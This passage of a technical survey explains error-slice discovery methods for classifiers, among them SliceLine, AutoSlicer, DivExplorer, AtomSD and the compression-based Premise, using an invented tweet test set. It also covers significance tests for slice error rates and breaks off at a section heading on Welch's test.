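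SliceLine uses these counts to calculate the highest score a longer rule could reach. It also sets a minimum slice size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger, which is 32 tweets in the invented test set. If a word occurs in 120 tweets, 30 of them mislabelled, the best possible combination with that word would keep all 30 errors in a slice of 32 tweets, which scores −0.20 at *α* = 0.95. SliceLine can therefore skip every such combination without looking at the data again, even though the word's own error rate, 25%, is above the baseline.

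"Bank" has 36 errors, so its best case is a slice of 36 tweets, all mislabelled, which would score 0.52. That is above zero, so SliceLine has to examine combinations with "bank" unless its list is already full of slices that score at least 0.52. This ceiling on the score gets tighter as rules get longer, because a rule with three conditions contains three pairs and SliceLine uses the lowest counts among them. If it has already ruled out one of the pairs, it drops the triple too.

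The pruned search finds the same top scores as a search through all the combinations, because adding a condition to a rule never adds examples to its slice. If the ceiling for a pair is too low, it is also too low for every longer rule that contains the pair.

SliceLine evaluates the remaining candidates by multiplying two tables of zeros and ones. One table records which conditions each example meets, and the other records which conditions each rule contains. Their product gives the number of each rule's conditions that each example meets. For a two-condition rule, the examples with a 2 form the slice. Ordinary numerical software does this multiplication very efficiently. On the census data, with up to three conditions per rule, the whole search took 5.6 seconds on a server with 112 virtual cores. Chung and colleagues had reported more than 100 seconds for their lattice search with a single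 worker, but the two times are hard to compare because the hardware differed.

Sagadeeva and Boehm didn't test text, but most columns in their largest dataset were very rare, as most words are in text. The dataset held 192 million records of online advertising and nearly 76 million columns. Only 209 columns reached the minimum size, and a cluster of computers searched rules with up to six conditions in under 45 minutes.

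Correlated columns make the search harder. When several conditions nearly always occur together, even long combinations of them match many examples, so they can't be ruled out as too small. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit the search to three or four conditions on three of their datasets. Fixed phrases would cause the same problem in text, and they would also make the results repetitive. If "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, then "Hong", "Kong" and the pair define the same slice and get the same score, so they could take three places on a short list.

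The method is still in use. In 2025, Gannamaneni and colleagues applied it to combinations of tags that CLIP had given to photographs, and found slices such as people with a hat and no beard.

### Putting the most promising rules first

When a complete search would take too much computation, the order of the candidates matters. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) orders them by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the slice were no different from the data as a whole. It first tests each condition on its own. It reports the significant ones and, like Slice Finder, doesn't extend them. The others go into a queue, lowest p-value first. In each round, it takes rules from the front of the queue, adds one condition to each, tests the new rules, and adds those that aren't significant to the queue. It stops after a fixed number of rounds.

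The idea is that a slice that narrowly misses significance is more likely than others to contain a worse slice. This often held in tests on tabular data. On records of electricity prices, the method found 90% of the significant slices within its first 14,000 candidates, while searching row by row or in random order took about 20,000. On census data, it took fewer than 12,000 candidates, compared with about 25,000 for the other searches. On two bigger datasets, covering traffic stops and car insurance, only this method finished within eight hours.

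These counts include every significant slice as a success, even any that were significant by chance. There may have been quite a few of these chance results, because Liu and colleagues allowed slices as small as one example. In one comparison, the ordered search found more significant slices (374) than the search through all candidates (303), which they attribute to the random resampling in their significance test.

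The ordering also comes without a guarantee because, as Liu and colleagues point out, significance, unlike size, doesn't change in one direction as rules get longer. "Sick" and "beat" each have exactly the baseline error rate, so their p-values are as high as possible and both words go to the back of the queue. If the search stops early, their combination is among the first it misses.

### Learning rules in rounds

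Gao and colleagues use SkopeRules, a Python library that extracts rules from many decision trees. They run it repeatedly so that each round can find errors that previous rounds missed. They don't try to examine all combinations or rank them.

The method first divides the data into smaller sets, because the rule learner works poorly on large ones. It divides ViLBERT's questions about pictures into 65 types, such as "what time" and "how many". For RoBERTa's common-sense questions, from CommonsenseQA, it clusters the errors into two groups and combines each group with all the correctly answered questions. In each round, the learner returns rules whose error rate is at least 60%, then the program removes the examples they cover and chooses its 100 columns again. This continues for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if no rule reaches 60%.

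The high threshold limits which slices this method can find. ViLBERT scored about 69% on the development data, so a slice needed roughly twice the model's overall error rate to qualify. In the invented test set, "bank" would not qualify with an error rate of 30%, nor would "sick" and "beat" with 50%, but "bank" and "river" would just qualify.

Removing covered examples reduces repetition. Once the examples covered by a rule for "married" were removed from the census data, few husbands would be left for a second rule to describe. But the order of discovery then affects which slices are found, much as the order of splits affects a tree. If a slice shares most of its errors with an earlier one, what remains of it may fall below 60%, and the method will never report that slice.

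Gao and colleagues also set aside 10% of the data and dropped every rule with an error rate below 60% on it. For rules that match few tweets, passing this check depends largely on chance. About four of the 40 tweets with "bank" and "river" would be in the 10%, and the rule would survive only if at least three of them were errors. Even if the rule's true error rate is 60%, that happens slightly less than half of the time.

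The rules that survived were narrow, especially for ViLBERT. Its 404 rules covered 14.1% of its errors, an average of about 0.035% per rule if they don't overlap. RoBERTa's 81 rules covered 60.8%, an average of about 0.75%, but RoBERTa made far fewer errors, so each one is a larger share of the total. Three of RoBERTa's rules have published coverage figures of 4.24%, 1.41% and 1.06%, which fit 12, 4 and 3 errors out of 283. If that is right, the rule about where birds live, which has an error rate of 100%, covers only three questions.

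Gao and colleagues compared SkopeRules with four other ways of predicting errors: a decision tree, logistic regression, a clustering method and a small neural network. SkopeRules was competitive when only precise predictions counted, and neither the tree nor the clustering method reached very high precision. But SkopeRules found a smaller share of the errors than the others did, partly because the 60% threshold excludes every weaker rule.

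### What the searches cost on text

On text, the number of columns can make these searches very slow. Hedderich and colleagues left Slice Finder out of their 2022 comparison because it did not complete a single run within 12 hours. Their own method, Premise, which selects a small set of rules by how well they compress the data, took under 20 minutes on each of two sets of questions about pictures. It took up to four hours on news and other text with about 23,000 distinct words. All runs used an ordinary desktop computer.

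Slice Finder's failure is unsurprising given the size of the vocabularies. The two sets of questions contained 2,429 and 5,351 distinct words, which form about 2.9 million and 14.3 million pairs. The lattice search has no minimum slice size, so it can't discard rare words early. A decision tree did finish, but it returned 4,309 rules for the first set and 3,371 for the second, more than anyone would read.

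The comparison doesn't rule out complete searches on text. Hedderich and colleagues did not test SliceLine, and a minimum size of 1% would probably have removed most of the words before the search reached any pairs. In the first set, a word would have to occur in at least 281 of the 28,032 questions. This limit would make the search fast, but it could also remove rare patterns such as "on", "wall" and "hanging", which Premise found.

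## How many conditions a rule may have and how small a slice may be

Each added condition multiplies the number of candidate rules and shrinks the slices. The 500 words form 20.7 million rules with three conditions and about 2.6 billion with four. If each word occurs in 5% of the 2,400 invented tweets, independently of the others, then 120 tweets contain a given word, about six contain a given pair, and most triples match no tweet.

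Real words are not independent, but the long rules that still match a reasonable number of tweets tend to be fixed phrases.

Small slices also give unreliable error rates. If the true error rate is 20%, the rate measured on *n* tweets has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*):

| Tweets in the slice | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 120 | 3.7 points |
| 40 | 6.3 points |
| 6 | 16.3 points |

About a third of all six-tweet slices would contain at least two errors by chance, which makes an error rate of 33% or more.

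### Caps on length

Yuan and colleagues say they limit rules in iSEA to two conditions because few texts contain several chosen words at once, which makes the description of the errors unreliable, and because long rules are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe a search that tests combinations of two or three conditions. The overview of their public code points to the notebooks that generate the rules but gives no maximum. The limit appears among the principles for presenting rules, so the program may test combinations of three without displaying them.

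The discrepancy matters less than one might expect from the 20.7 million triples, because iSEA also requires a slice to hold 5% of the data. Two independent, equally common words must each occur in about 22% of the texts to appear together in 5% of them. Three such words must each occur in about 37%, and few words in tweets are that common, other than function words such as "the". The cap also applies to conditions rather than words, so the phrase "kim jong un" counts as only one of the two allowed conditions.

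Other tools let the user limit the number of conditions or set no limit. AutoSlicer has settings for the maximum number of conditions and the minimum slice size, which Liu and colleagues set to three conditions and one example in their experiments. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, a tool for tabular data that returns every rule with at least a user-chosen minimum support, however many conditions the rule has. With the minimum at 1%, this took under 20 seconds on five of their six datasets, but none of the six had more than 21 columns.

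### What a minimum size hides

Pastor and colleagues give two reasons for setting a minimum support. Error rates in small slices fluctuate, and a problem that affects more of the data probably matters more. The first reason calls for a minimum number of examples, because the fluctuation depends on that number, while the second calls for a minimum share of the data.

iSEA's 5% threshold serves neither reason well. In the invented test set, a word could occur in 119 tweets, all mislabelled, and account for almost a quarter of the 480 errors without appearing in the results.

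In a test set of 24,000 tweets, the same threshold would exclude a word with 1,000 matches, which is plenty for measuring an error rate. A slice needs 64 tweets to keep the standard error at five percentage points when the true error rate is 20%. That is 2.7% of the smaller test set and 0.27% of the larger one. A percentage threshold can also be too lenient. One of Pastor and colleagues' datasets has 1,000 loan applicants, so a minimum of 1% allows slices of ten people.

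A minimum share of the errors would suit the second reason better than a minimum share of the texts. "Bank" and "river" together cover 1.7% of the tweets but 5% of the errors.

### Putting short rules first

Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder has no fixed minimum slice size. It ranks the slices that pass its tests first by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by largest effect size. With a minimum effect size of 0.2, the slice of tweets containing "bank" ranks above the slice containing both "sick" and "beat" because it has one condition rather than two. Each slice holds 120 tweets, but the classifier gets 36 wrong in the first and 60 in the second. In iSEA, the user can sort the rules by support or error rate.

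Slice Finder also does not extend a rule that already qualifies, so it misses "bank" with "river" at a minimum of 0.2. Skipping these extensions saves work. AutoSlicer skips them too, and in Liu and colleagues' row-by-row search, doing so helped cut the number of candidates from 63,861 to 29,079 on census data and from 30,000 to 23,499 on electricity prices.

Pastor and colleagues constructed a case in which the ban gives the wrong answer. They generated 50,000 examples with ten random yes/no features and trained a classifier to recognise those in which the first three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, were equal. Then they reversed the correct label for half of those examples. If the classifier had learned its task perfectly, the error rates would be as follows:

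| Rule | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All examples | 12.5% |
| *a* = 1 | 12.5% |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 | 25% |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 | 50% |

The errors belong to two groups, one with all three features at 1 and one with all three at 0. With its default effect-size threshold and up to three conditions allowed, Slice Finder returned the six two-condition slices that contain these groups and stopped. It found the two groups only after the researchers raised the minimum effect size to 1.65, a value nobody would know to choose in advance. DivExplorer ranked the two groups first. A search capped at two conditions would have missed them at any threshold.

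Pastor and colleagues also tested whether this matters to people reading the output. They trained a network on criminal records in which they had marked everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as a reoffender, and asked 35 computer science students to find the affected group. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the group or one of its two conditions. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's results named only one condition. The percentages are rough because only about nine students used each tool, but partial answers would be expected from a list that leaves out the pair.

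### Checking a second condition

A rule with two conditions can have a high error rate simply because one of them does. To find out whether the second condition adds anything, one has to compare tweets with and without it *inside the first slice*. Suppose "today" also occurs in 40 of the 120 tweets with "bank":

| Second word | "bank" with it | "bank" without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 45 points |
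| "today" | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 23 of 80 (28.8%) | 3.7 points |

"Bank" and "today" together are 12.5 points above the baseline, which looks better than the 10 points for "bank" alone. But nearly all of that comes from "bank". With slices of 40 and 80 tweets, the difference in the last column has a standard error of about nine points, so the effect of "today" is well within chance, while that of "river" is five standard errors from zero. (If "river" was the best of hundreds of words tried, the evidence is weaker than that.)

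The same check is needed for "river", which might account for the errors without "bank". Suppose "river" occurs in 80 tweets, 28 of them mislabelled. If 60% of the 40 that also contain "bank" are mislabelled, but only 10% of the other 40, the rule needs both words.

DivExplorer can do a simpler version of this check automatically. It removes each condition in turn and drops the rule if any removal changes the error rate by no more than a set amount. Removing "today" changes the rate from 32.5% to 30%, so a cutoff of five points drops the longer rule. The rule with "river" and "bank" stays, because removing "river" lowers its rate from 60% to 30% and removing "bank" lowers it to 35%. When Pastor and colleagues searched census data for high rates of false positives (cases that a classifier wrongly assigns to the class of interest), the same cutoff reduced 4,534 rules to 40.

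However, the cutoff doesn't account for slice size, and the example in the *DivExplorer* software documentation uses one point, which would keep "today". A high cutoff can miss an increase in errors that builds up over several conditions. If adding three conditions one at a time gives error rates of 30%, 34% and 38%, a cutoff of five points removes both longer rules, although the longest has an error rate eight points higher than the first.

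### Dividing the excess among the conditions

"Bank" and "river" together are 40 points above the baseline. To divide this excess between the two words, Pastor and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. It adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the error rate:

| Order | Added by "bank" | Added by "river" |
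|---|---|---|
| "bank" first | 10 | 30 |
| "river" first | 25 | 15 |
| Average | 17.5 | 22.5 |

The averages sum to the rule's full excess. Three conditions can be added in six orders, and the calculation uses the error rate of every shorter version of the rule. DivExplorer has already computed these rates, since a shorter version matches at least as many examples and so also meets the minimum support.

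For "sick" and "beat", the method assigns 15 points to each word, although neither has any excess by itself.

Pastor and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated 8.8% as high risk. The figure was 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. Prior offences contributed the most to this 22-percentage-point difference, followed by race, while being male added little.

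Adding a condition can also bring a slice's rate closer to the average. The rate for African-American men was 6.2 points above average, but for those with no prior offences it was 0.9 points above. Pastor and colleagues call such conditions "corrective". A search that stops at the first sufficiently weak slice won't find them.

The shares are harder to interpret when conditions overlap. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together and the error rate on texts containing them is 10 points above the baseline, each word gets a share of five points, although a rule with either word alone has the full 10-point increase. DivExplorer's pruning removes the pair because adding one word to the other doesn't change the error rate, but it leaves the two single words as separate rules for the same slice.

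### Why one score can prefer the wrong group

When a slice splits into two parts, at least one part has an error rate as high as the whole. A search for the highest error rate therefore tends towards smaller slices, and with enough conditions it ends at single mislabelled tweets with an error rate of 100%. Many methods counter this by combining size and deviation in one score. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* that such a score can favour a large group with nothing unusual about it.

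One simulation had a numeric outcome and two groups. Group A, with 8% of the population, differed from the rest, and group B, with 15%, did not. Each group's score was its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the group's outcomes follow the same distribution as everyone's and positive otherwise, multiplied by its share of the population. With 30 examples from A and 57 from B, the score ranked B first in more than 20% of 300 trials. B's true divergence is zero, but an estimate from a small sample is usually higher, and multiplying by the group's share rescales this error without removing it.

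Error rates have the same problem. A common score, weighted relative accuracy, multiplies a slice's share of the data by the difference between its error rate and the baseline, so it ranks slices by how many more errors they have than the baseline predicts. The slice for "bank" and "river" has 24 errors where the baseline predicts 8, or 16 extra. For a word that occurs in half of the 2,400 tweets and has nothing to do with the errors, the baseline predicts 240 errors, with a standard deviation of about 10. Roughly one in twenty such words would have at least 17 extra errors by chance and outrank that slice, although 17 extra errors would bring the word's error rate to only about 21%.

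Yang and colleagues object to combining size and deviation into a single score, because the score fixes how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. This objection would also apply to SliceLine's score. They prefer to let the user set a minimum size and then look for the group that deviates most.

Their main theorem assumes that the data divide into regions, called atoms, that the outcome has the same probabilities everywhere within an atom, and that an atom can be cut to any size. Then, for every minimum size, there is a best group that consists of whole atoms plus part of at most one other.

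Suppose a group contains part of an atom with a 60% error rate and part of one with a 50% error rate. Replacing members of the second atom with members of the first keeps the group the same size and raises its error rate. This can continue until the first atom is completely inside the group or the second is completely outside. Divergence also counts unusually low error rates, so increasing it may require the opposite swap, but one of the two directions always works if the atoms' error rates differ.

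If "bank" and "river" define one atom, "sick" and "beat" define another, the two don't overlap, and no other atom has an error rate as high as 50%, the best groups are:

| Minimum size | Best group | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | All 40 riverbank tweets | 60% |
| 120 | Those 40 and any 80 of the "sick" and "beat" tweets | 53.3% |
| 160 | Both atoms | 52.5% |

The group of 160 consists of tweets that contain either "bank" and "river" or "sick" and "beat", so a single rule joined by "and" can't describe it. The tweets containing "sick" form a large enough group, at 400, but their error rate is only 20%. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that methods restricted to one "and" rule will generally miss the best group.

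The combined group may be exactly what someone filling a clinical trial, one of their examples, needs. It is less useful to a developer who wants to understand errors, because it mixes text about riverbanks with praise for music, and two separate rules would be clearer.

Yang and colleagues' method, AtomSD, estimates the atoms with a decision tree and then adds and removes them one at a time. On 19 tabular datasets with numeric outcomes, it gave the best result in 78 of 95 combinations of dataset and minimum group size. The margin is partly due to the set-up, because the four competing methods ran at their default settings and scored zero whenever they returned no group of the required size, which happened often at the higher minimums. Yang and colleagues also found that divergence estimates varied widely for groups with fewer than 50 training examples, whichever method found them.

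They did not test AtomSD on text or on classification errors. On text, the first step could be the weak point, because AtomSD can only combine atoms that its tree has separated, and the tree may never split on words like "sick" and "beat" if neither is linked to errors on its own.

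## Choosing a small set of rules by compression

A ranked list of rules tends to be repetitive. If the four words of a fixed phrase only ever occur together, their combinations form fifteen rules that match the same texts and get the same score. Hedderich and colleagues saw lists in which a single failure appeared in ten or more variants. Someone who reads the top twenty rules may therefore learn about only two failures.

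Judging rules one at a time doesn't remove duplicates, because a duplicate is as significant as the original. Even DivExplorer's pruning leaves "Hong" and "Kong" as two separate rules. Walter, Fischer and Vreeken point out in *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search* (2023) that methods based on significance tests often return tens of thousands of redundant patterns, even on small data. Keeping only the highest-scoring rules gives a shorter list that can still be repetitive.

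Premise, the method that Hedderich and colleagues developed for text, scores a set of rules as a whole. It includes a rule only if the rule contributes something beyond the others in the set, and it measures that contribution in bits.

### Learning as compression

The minimum description length principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them, counting the explanation itself. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three strings of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, in no particular order. That imbalance is also a regularity, and it makes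 it possible to compress the string to roughly 7,200 bits.

In the simplest version, the total length has two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the data, given the explanation.

A more complicated explanation takes more bits to state, but it fits the data more closely and so leaves less of the data to spell out. The total number of bits is lowest at some intermediate level of complexity.

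*The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (Galbrun, 2020) explains that compression is used here only to compare explanations, so only the compressed lengths matter. These lengths need not be whole numbers of bits, and nobody has to produce the compressed file.

### What a rule saves and what it costs

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which words occur in which texts, and both already know which texts the classifier got wrong. In the toy example with five questions about pictures, "how" and "many" occur together in two questions. There are ten ways to choose two questions out of five, so identifying the pair takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Both questions are among the three that the classifier got wrong. If the sender handles the wrong and right answers separately, only three possibilities remain, which takes 1.6 bits and saves 1.7. For "ducks", which occurs in two of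 the three wrong questions and both of the right ones, handling them separately saves only 0.7 bits.

Premise encodes the positions of a rule separately for the two groups in this way. If the classifier is wrong on *W* examples and right on *R*, and the rule matches *w* and *r* of them, the code length is

log₂ C(*W*, *w*) + log₂ C(*R*, *r*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The more unevenly the matches fall, the shorter the code.

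Against this saving stands the cost of the model, since the sender also has to state each rule. Premise's own accounting is more detailed, but flat prices are enough to show how it works. In the invented test set of 2,400 tweets with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, naming a word takes log₂ 5,000 = 12.3 bits. The receiver also has to know how many of the 480 errors and of the 1,920 correct labels the rule matches, which takes another 8.9 and 10.9 bits. (A single word needs a count anyway, so for a one-word rule the extra cost of the counts is only 8.6 bits.)

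Suppose also that "Hong" and "Kong" occur in 40 tweets, always together, and that the classifier mislabels eight of them, which is the baseline rate of 20%.

| Rule | Tweets | Errors | Bits saved | Bits paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 120 | 36 | 8.8 | 20.9 | −12.1 |
| "bank" and "river" | 40 | 24 | 132.0 | 44.4 | +87.6 |
| "Hong" and "Kong" | 40 | 8 | 292.2 | 44.4 | +247.8 |

The rule "bank" is left out because it saves only 8.8 bits, while naming one word out of 5,000 takes 12.3. The saving corresponds to a probability: if the 480 errors were scattered over the tweets at random, exactly 36 would land on the tweets with "bank" about once in 436 tries, and log₂ 436 is 8.8. A one-word rule therefore has to show a split rarer than one in 5,000 just to offset the bits used to name its word. This requirement accounts for the number of words the search could have picked. "Bank"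 would need 47 errors instead of 36 to be included.

More data would also help, because the number of bits a rule saves grows roughly in proportion to the test set, while the number needed to encode the rule hardly changes. With 24,000 tweets and the same rates, "bank" would save 57 bits and take about 24 to encode. The method therefore needs no minimum support like iSEA's 5%.

"Bank" and "river" together save 132 bits, of which about 25 come from the uneven split between errors and correct labels. The other 107 are unrelated to errors. They come from sending the two words as a pair, which takes fewer bits than sending them separately whenever they occur together more often than by chance.

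Once this rule is in the set, a second rule for "bank" adds little. The error rate among the remaining 80 tweets with "bank" is 15%, and encoding them separately saves less than four bits. Compression removes repetition because the second rule must be encoded in full but saves bits only on the tweets the first rule doesn't cover.

In the last row, "Hong" and "Kong" save almost three times as much as the riverbanks, although the pair is useless for predicting errors. With this simplified code, compression alone would fill the set with common phrases, so Premise needs something else to keep them out.

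### The search

Premise starts with single words and builds candidates by adding a word to a rule or merging two rules. It keeps only candidates that pass Fisher's exact test at a threshold of 0.01. This test checks whether errors and correct labels split more unevenly than chance would explain. Premise then accepts the candidate that saves the most bits, and repeats this process until no candidate saves any.

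The test rejects "Hong" and "Kong" because their error rate equals the baseline. It also seems to matter a great deal in practice. When Hedderich and colleagues switched it off in their experiments with planted rules, the F1 score fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

A greedy search like this isn't guaranteed to find the shortest description. The number of possible rules doubles with each additional word, and the number of possible sets of rules doubles with each additional rule, so there are too many to check. The search should be able to find the pair "sick" and "beat", although neither word predicts errors alone, because it scores the pair by the errors on texts that contain both words. But it would probably miss a combination of three words if none of the pairs within it saved any bits, because it would have no pair to extend.

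The method also gives no guarantee about the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported rules that are not real. Hedderich and colleagues do not correct the threshold of 0.01 for the number of candidates they test. The bits needed to name the words make up for this when the rule is a single word, as "bank" shows, but may not when it is a phrase. If the words of a phrase usually occur together, that alone can save enough bits to offset the bits needed to name them, and then only the uncorrected test can reject the phrase. If a test set contains 3,000 common phrases that have nothing to do with errors, up to 30 of them could pass the test by chance, and each would also save many bits.

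The code lengths assigned to rules are also open to dispute. Grünwald warns that the same explanation can be long in one code and short in another, so the choice of code risks making the result arbitrary. Galbrun mentions that designers of such codes are accused of biasing the results. A designer who dislikes long rules can assign them longer codes. That may be reasonable if it reflects what readers can use, but the short list then partly reflects the designer's preferences, and the claim that the data compress best this way is weaker than it sounds.

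### Rules with alternatives

Premise can also include alternatives in a rule. One rule it found for a model that answers questions about pictures combines "what" with one of "color", "colors" or "colour". Rules that only use "and" would need three entries to cover this, and the list might omit the rarer spellings.

Trying every possible group of words would take far too long, so Premise uses word embeddings to find candidates. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Premise searches the words with the most similar lists for alternatives to a given word and keeps those that improve compression. The embeddings don't depend on the classifier.

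The words in a group aren't always synonyms. Another rule combines "what" and "does" with "say", "like", "think", "know" or "want", which have different meanings but appear in the same position in a question. A reader can see roughly what these questions have in common, which is that the answer isn't simply an object in the picture.

### How well it recovers planted rules

Nobody knows all of a classifier's weaknesses on real data, so researchers test these methods by planting rules in artificial data and counting how many the methods recover. Hedderich and colleagues compared Premise with more than ten other methods on 10,000 samples with 1,000 items, which stand in for words. Some methods, including Slice Finder, were too slow to finish. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) reports that the seven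 that finished performed poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when the data contained only a few. Premise recovered the planted rules even with noise and with very unequal numbers of errors and correct labels.

Results deserve some caution when a method's inventors also designed the test data. Walter and colleagues gave Premise a harder test. Two of the three researchers, Fischer and Vreeken, had also worked on Premise, but here they were promoting a successor, a small neural network called DiffNaps. The team planted ten patterns of 5 to 15 features for each class, added features at random, and deleted 2.5% of the planted ones. Premise scored about 0.5 on a "soft" F1 that gives credit for partial matches. DiffNaps did much better, while decision trees and two rule learners recovered only small parts of the patterns.

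Premise's score also dropped quickly when Walter and colleagues deleted more of the planted features. Any rule that joins words with "and" has this weakness. If each word of a ten-word pattern has a 20% chance of being missing, the pattern remains complete in only 11% of its texts. Paraphrasing has much the same effect on a phrase. Alternatives in a rule help when the writer replaces a word with a neighbour, but not when the writer leaves it out.

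On artificial data with more than 20,000 features, Premise did not finish within the 24-hour limit, although it took at most four hours on real text with about 23,000 distinct words. This was probably because the artificial rows were much longer. At that size, each row contained two background patterns of 200 to 500 features, so it held hundreds of items, whereas a sentence holds a few dozen.

A real dataset that links symptoms to 41 diseases illustrates the benefit of compression. Premise described it with 187 patterns and DiffNaps with 838, and both scored 0.84 on a measure of how much of the data the patterns cover and how specific they are to one disease. SPuManTE, a method based on significance tests, returned about 2,000 patterns and scored 0.39.

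### What it found in two language tasks

Hedderich and colleagues applied Premise to two models that answer questions about pictures: the model published with the Visual7W dataset in 2016, and LXMERT from 2019. Both are long obsolete, but the rules show what the output looks like. These are some of those for the Visual7W model's errors:

| Rule | A question it matches |
|---|---|
| "how" and "many" | how many elephants are there |
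| "what" and one of "color", "colors", "colour" | what color is the bench |
| "on", "top" and "of" | what is on the top of the cake |
| "left" and "to" | what can be seen to the left |
| "on", "wall" and "hanging" | what is hanging on the wall |

A developer can see from the rules within seconds that the model has trouble with counting, colours and positions. Another rule contains only the placeholder that the model substitutes for words outside its vocabulary, and it may be the strongest hint at a simple cause. LXMERT, a newer model, had some of the same problems but no rule about colours, which suggests that it handled colours better.

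Premise looks for uneven splits between correct and incorrect answers in either direction, so it also returns rules for questions that the model answers unusually well. Some of these rules pointed to faults in the dataset rather than strengths of the model.

The second task was named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Hedderich and colleagues took a model that had done well in development but much worse on text from other sources. Premise returned 190 patterns, while Anchors, an older method designed to explain individual predictions by rules, returned about 4,100. The comparison is a little unfair because the output of a method that explains predictions one at a time naturally grows with the number of errors. Still, someone who wants an overview can read 190 patterns in an afternoon, but not 4,100. Premise's patterns revealed,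 among other things, differences in how the two kinds of text had been split into words and labelled. Hedderich and colleagues then used the patterns to choose examples for further training.

### From classifier errors to the output of language models

Premise compares two groups of texts, which don't have to be a classifier's errors and its correct predictions. Later work has mainly used it to compare the outputs of language models. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, which collects many outputs for two prompts or two models and runs Premise on the two collections. The documentation for *PyPremise* (m-hedderich), the Python version of the program, now lists this use first and classifier errors second.

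Researchers ran new tests with known answers for the new use. In one, they generated stories about a male doctor and switched the pronouns in some of them, so that the doctor was a man in half of the stories in one group and in 60% to 90% of those in the other. With 100 stories per group, Premise found the difference when the second group's share was 70% or higher but missed it at 60%. A method that ranks words by a weighted count found it every time.

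A method that requires significance at 0.01 should report nothing at 60%, because with 100 stories per group the gap between 50% and 60% is only about 1.4 standard errors. At 70% the gap is 2.9 standard errors, just enough to pass. The counting method always returns a number of top words set by the researchers, whether or not those words differ by more than chance.

The second test used formal emails to professors. A program had made half of them casual by replacing phrases of up to ten tokens (words and punctuation marks), for instance "Dear Professor" with "Hey". Premise had an F1 score of 0.37 when only exact matches counted, and every other method that could handle the data scored zero. Premise often found most of a phrase, such as "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" without "I" and "you". If any shared word counts as a match, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7, so about one reported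 pattern in ten shared no word with any planted phrase. The other methods scored zero partly because one can only return single words and the researchers capped another at four words to keep its running time bearable.

The third test turned positive film reviews negative by swapping adjectives for their opposites, with 5,000 reviews in each group. Nearly all the methods found the frequent adjectives. Premise, which is built to produce a short list rather than a complete one, missed many of the less common ones. Only PySubgroup, a subgroup-discovery program, still reliably found those of medium frequency.

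Language models performed poorly in these tests, but that result is now badly out of date. GPT-4o could not take 50 full stories per group because the request exceeded the service's limit on tokens per minute, so that failure does not reflect the model's ability to compare texts. These experiments do not show whether a current model would find the same differences without reporting imaginary ones.

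In real output, Spotlight found differences that nobody had planted. When the prompt asked for a story about a doctor, 73% of the doctors were women, but adding the name Smith made 99% of them men. Premise returned the pattern "He" and "he" for this change. After an upgrade from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini, more than 60% of the stories about a doctor's day mentioned oatmeal for breakfast, which few people would have thought to test for.

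In one study, 50 participants each read two groups of ten short texts and described how they differed. Without a pattern to guide them, only a quarter noticed that stories about a farm in Kansas and one in Kenya named different crops, and 54% reported differences that weren't real. Seeing a pattern raised the success rate, especially for the crops. But participants saw only correct patterns, so the study doesn't show how they would have interpreted a false one.

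All of these results depend on what an unordered set of words can express. The Spotlight paper leaves open whether such methods can detect differences in overall topic, order of events or information density.

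## Testing whether a high error rate could be chance

The classifier mislabels 36 of the 120 tweets with "bank", 12 more than expected at the baseline error rate. A classifier normally gives the same tweet the same label every time, so the element of chance is which tweets ended up in the test set. Chung and colleagues treat a slice and the rest of the data as samples of all the examples the model might be given. Different samples would have produced different error rates.

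A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that tweets with "bank" are no more error-prone than other tweets. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would also depend on how plausible the slice was to begin with.)

### The exact test

If "bank" has nothing to do with the errors, the 120 tweets that contain it are as good as a random draw from the 2,400. The number of errors in such a draw follows the hypergeometric distribution. When *N* tweets include *E* errors, a random group of *m* tweets contains exactly *k* errors with probability

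P(*k*) = C(*E*, *k*) × C(*N* − *E*, *m* − *k*) / C(*N*, *m*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Fisher's exact test adds up these probabilities for the observed count and everything worse. For 36 errors or more, that is

0.00229 + 0.00126 + 0.00066 + 0.00033 + … ≈ 0.0048,

so a random group of 120 tweets would do this badly about once in 200 draws. The normal approximation, which turns the chi-square score of 7.9 into a p-value, gives 0.0025, only half the exact value. For "bank" and "river", with 24 errors in 40 tweets, the exact p-value is about one in 40 million.

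These p-values are one-sided because they cover only high error rates. Repantis and colleagues also count low error rates, which for "bank" means 12 errors or fewer, and this raises the p-value to 0.0069. A one-sided test is reasonable for someone who decides before seeing the results to look only for weak slices.

### Welch's test and the effect size

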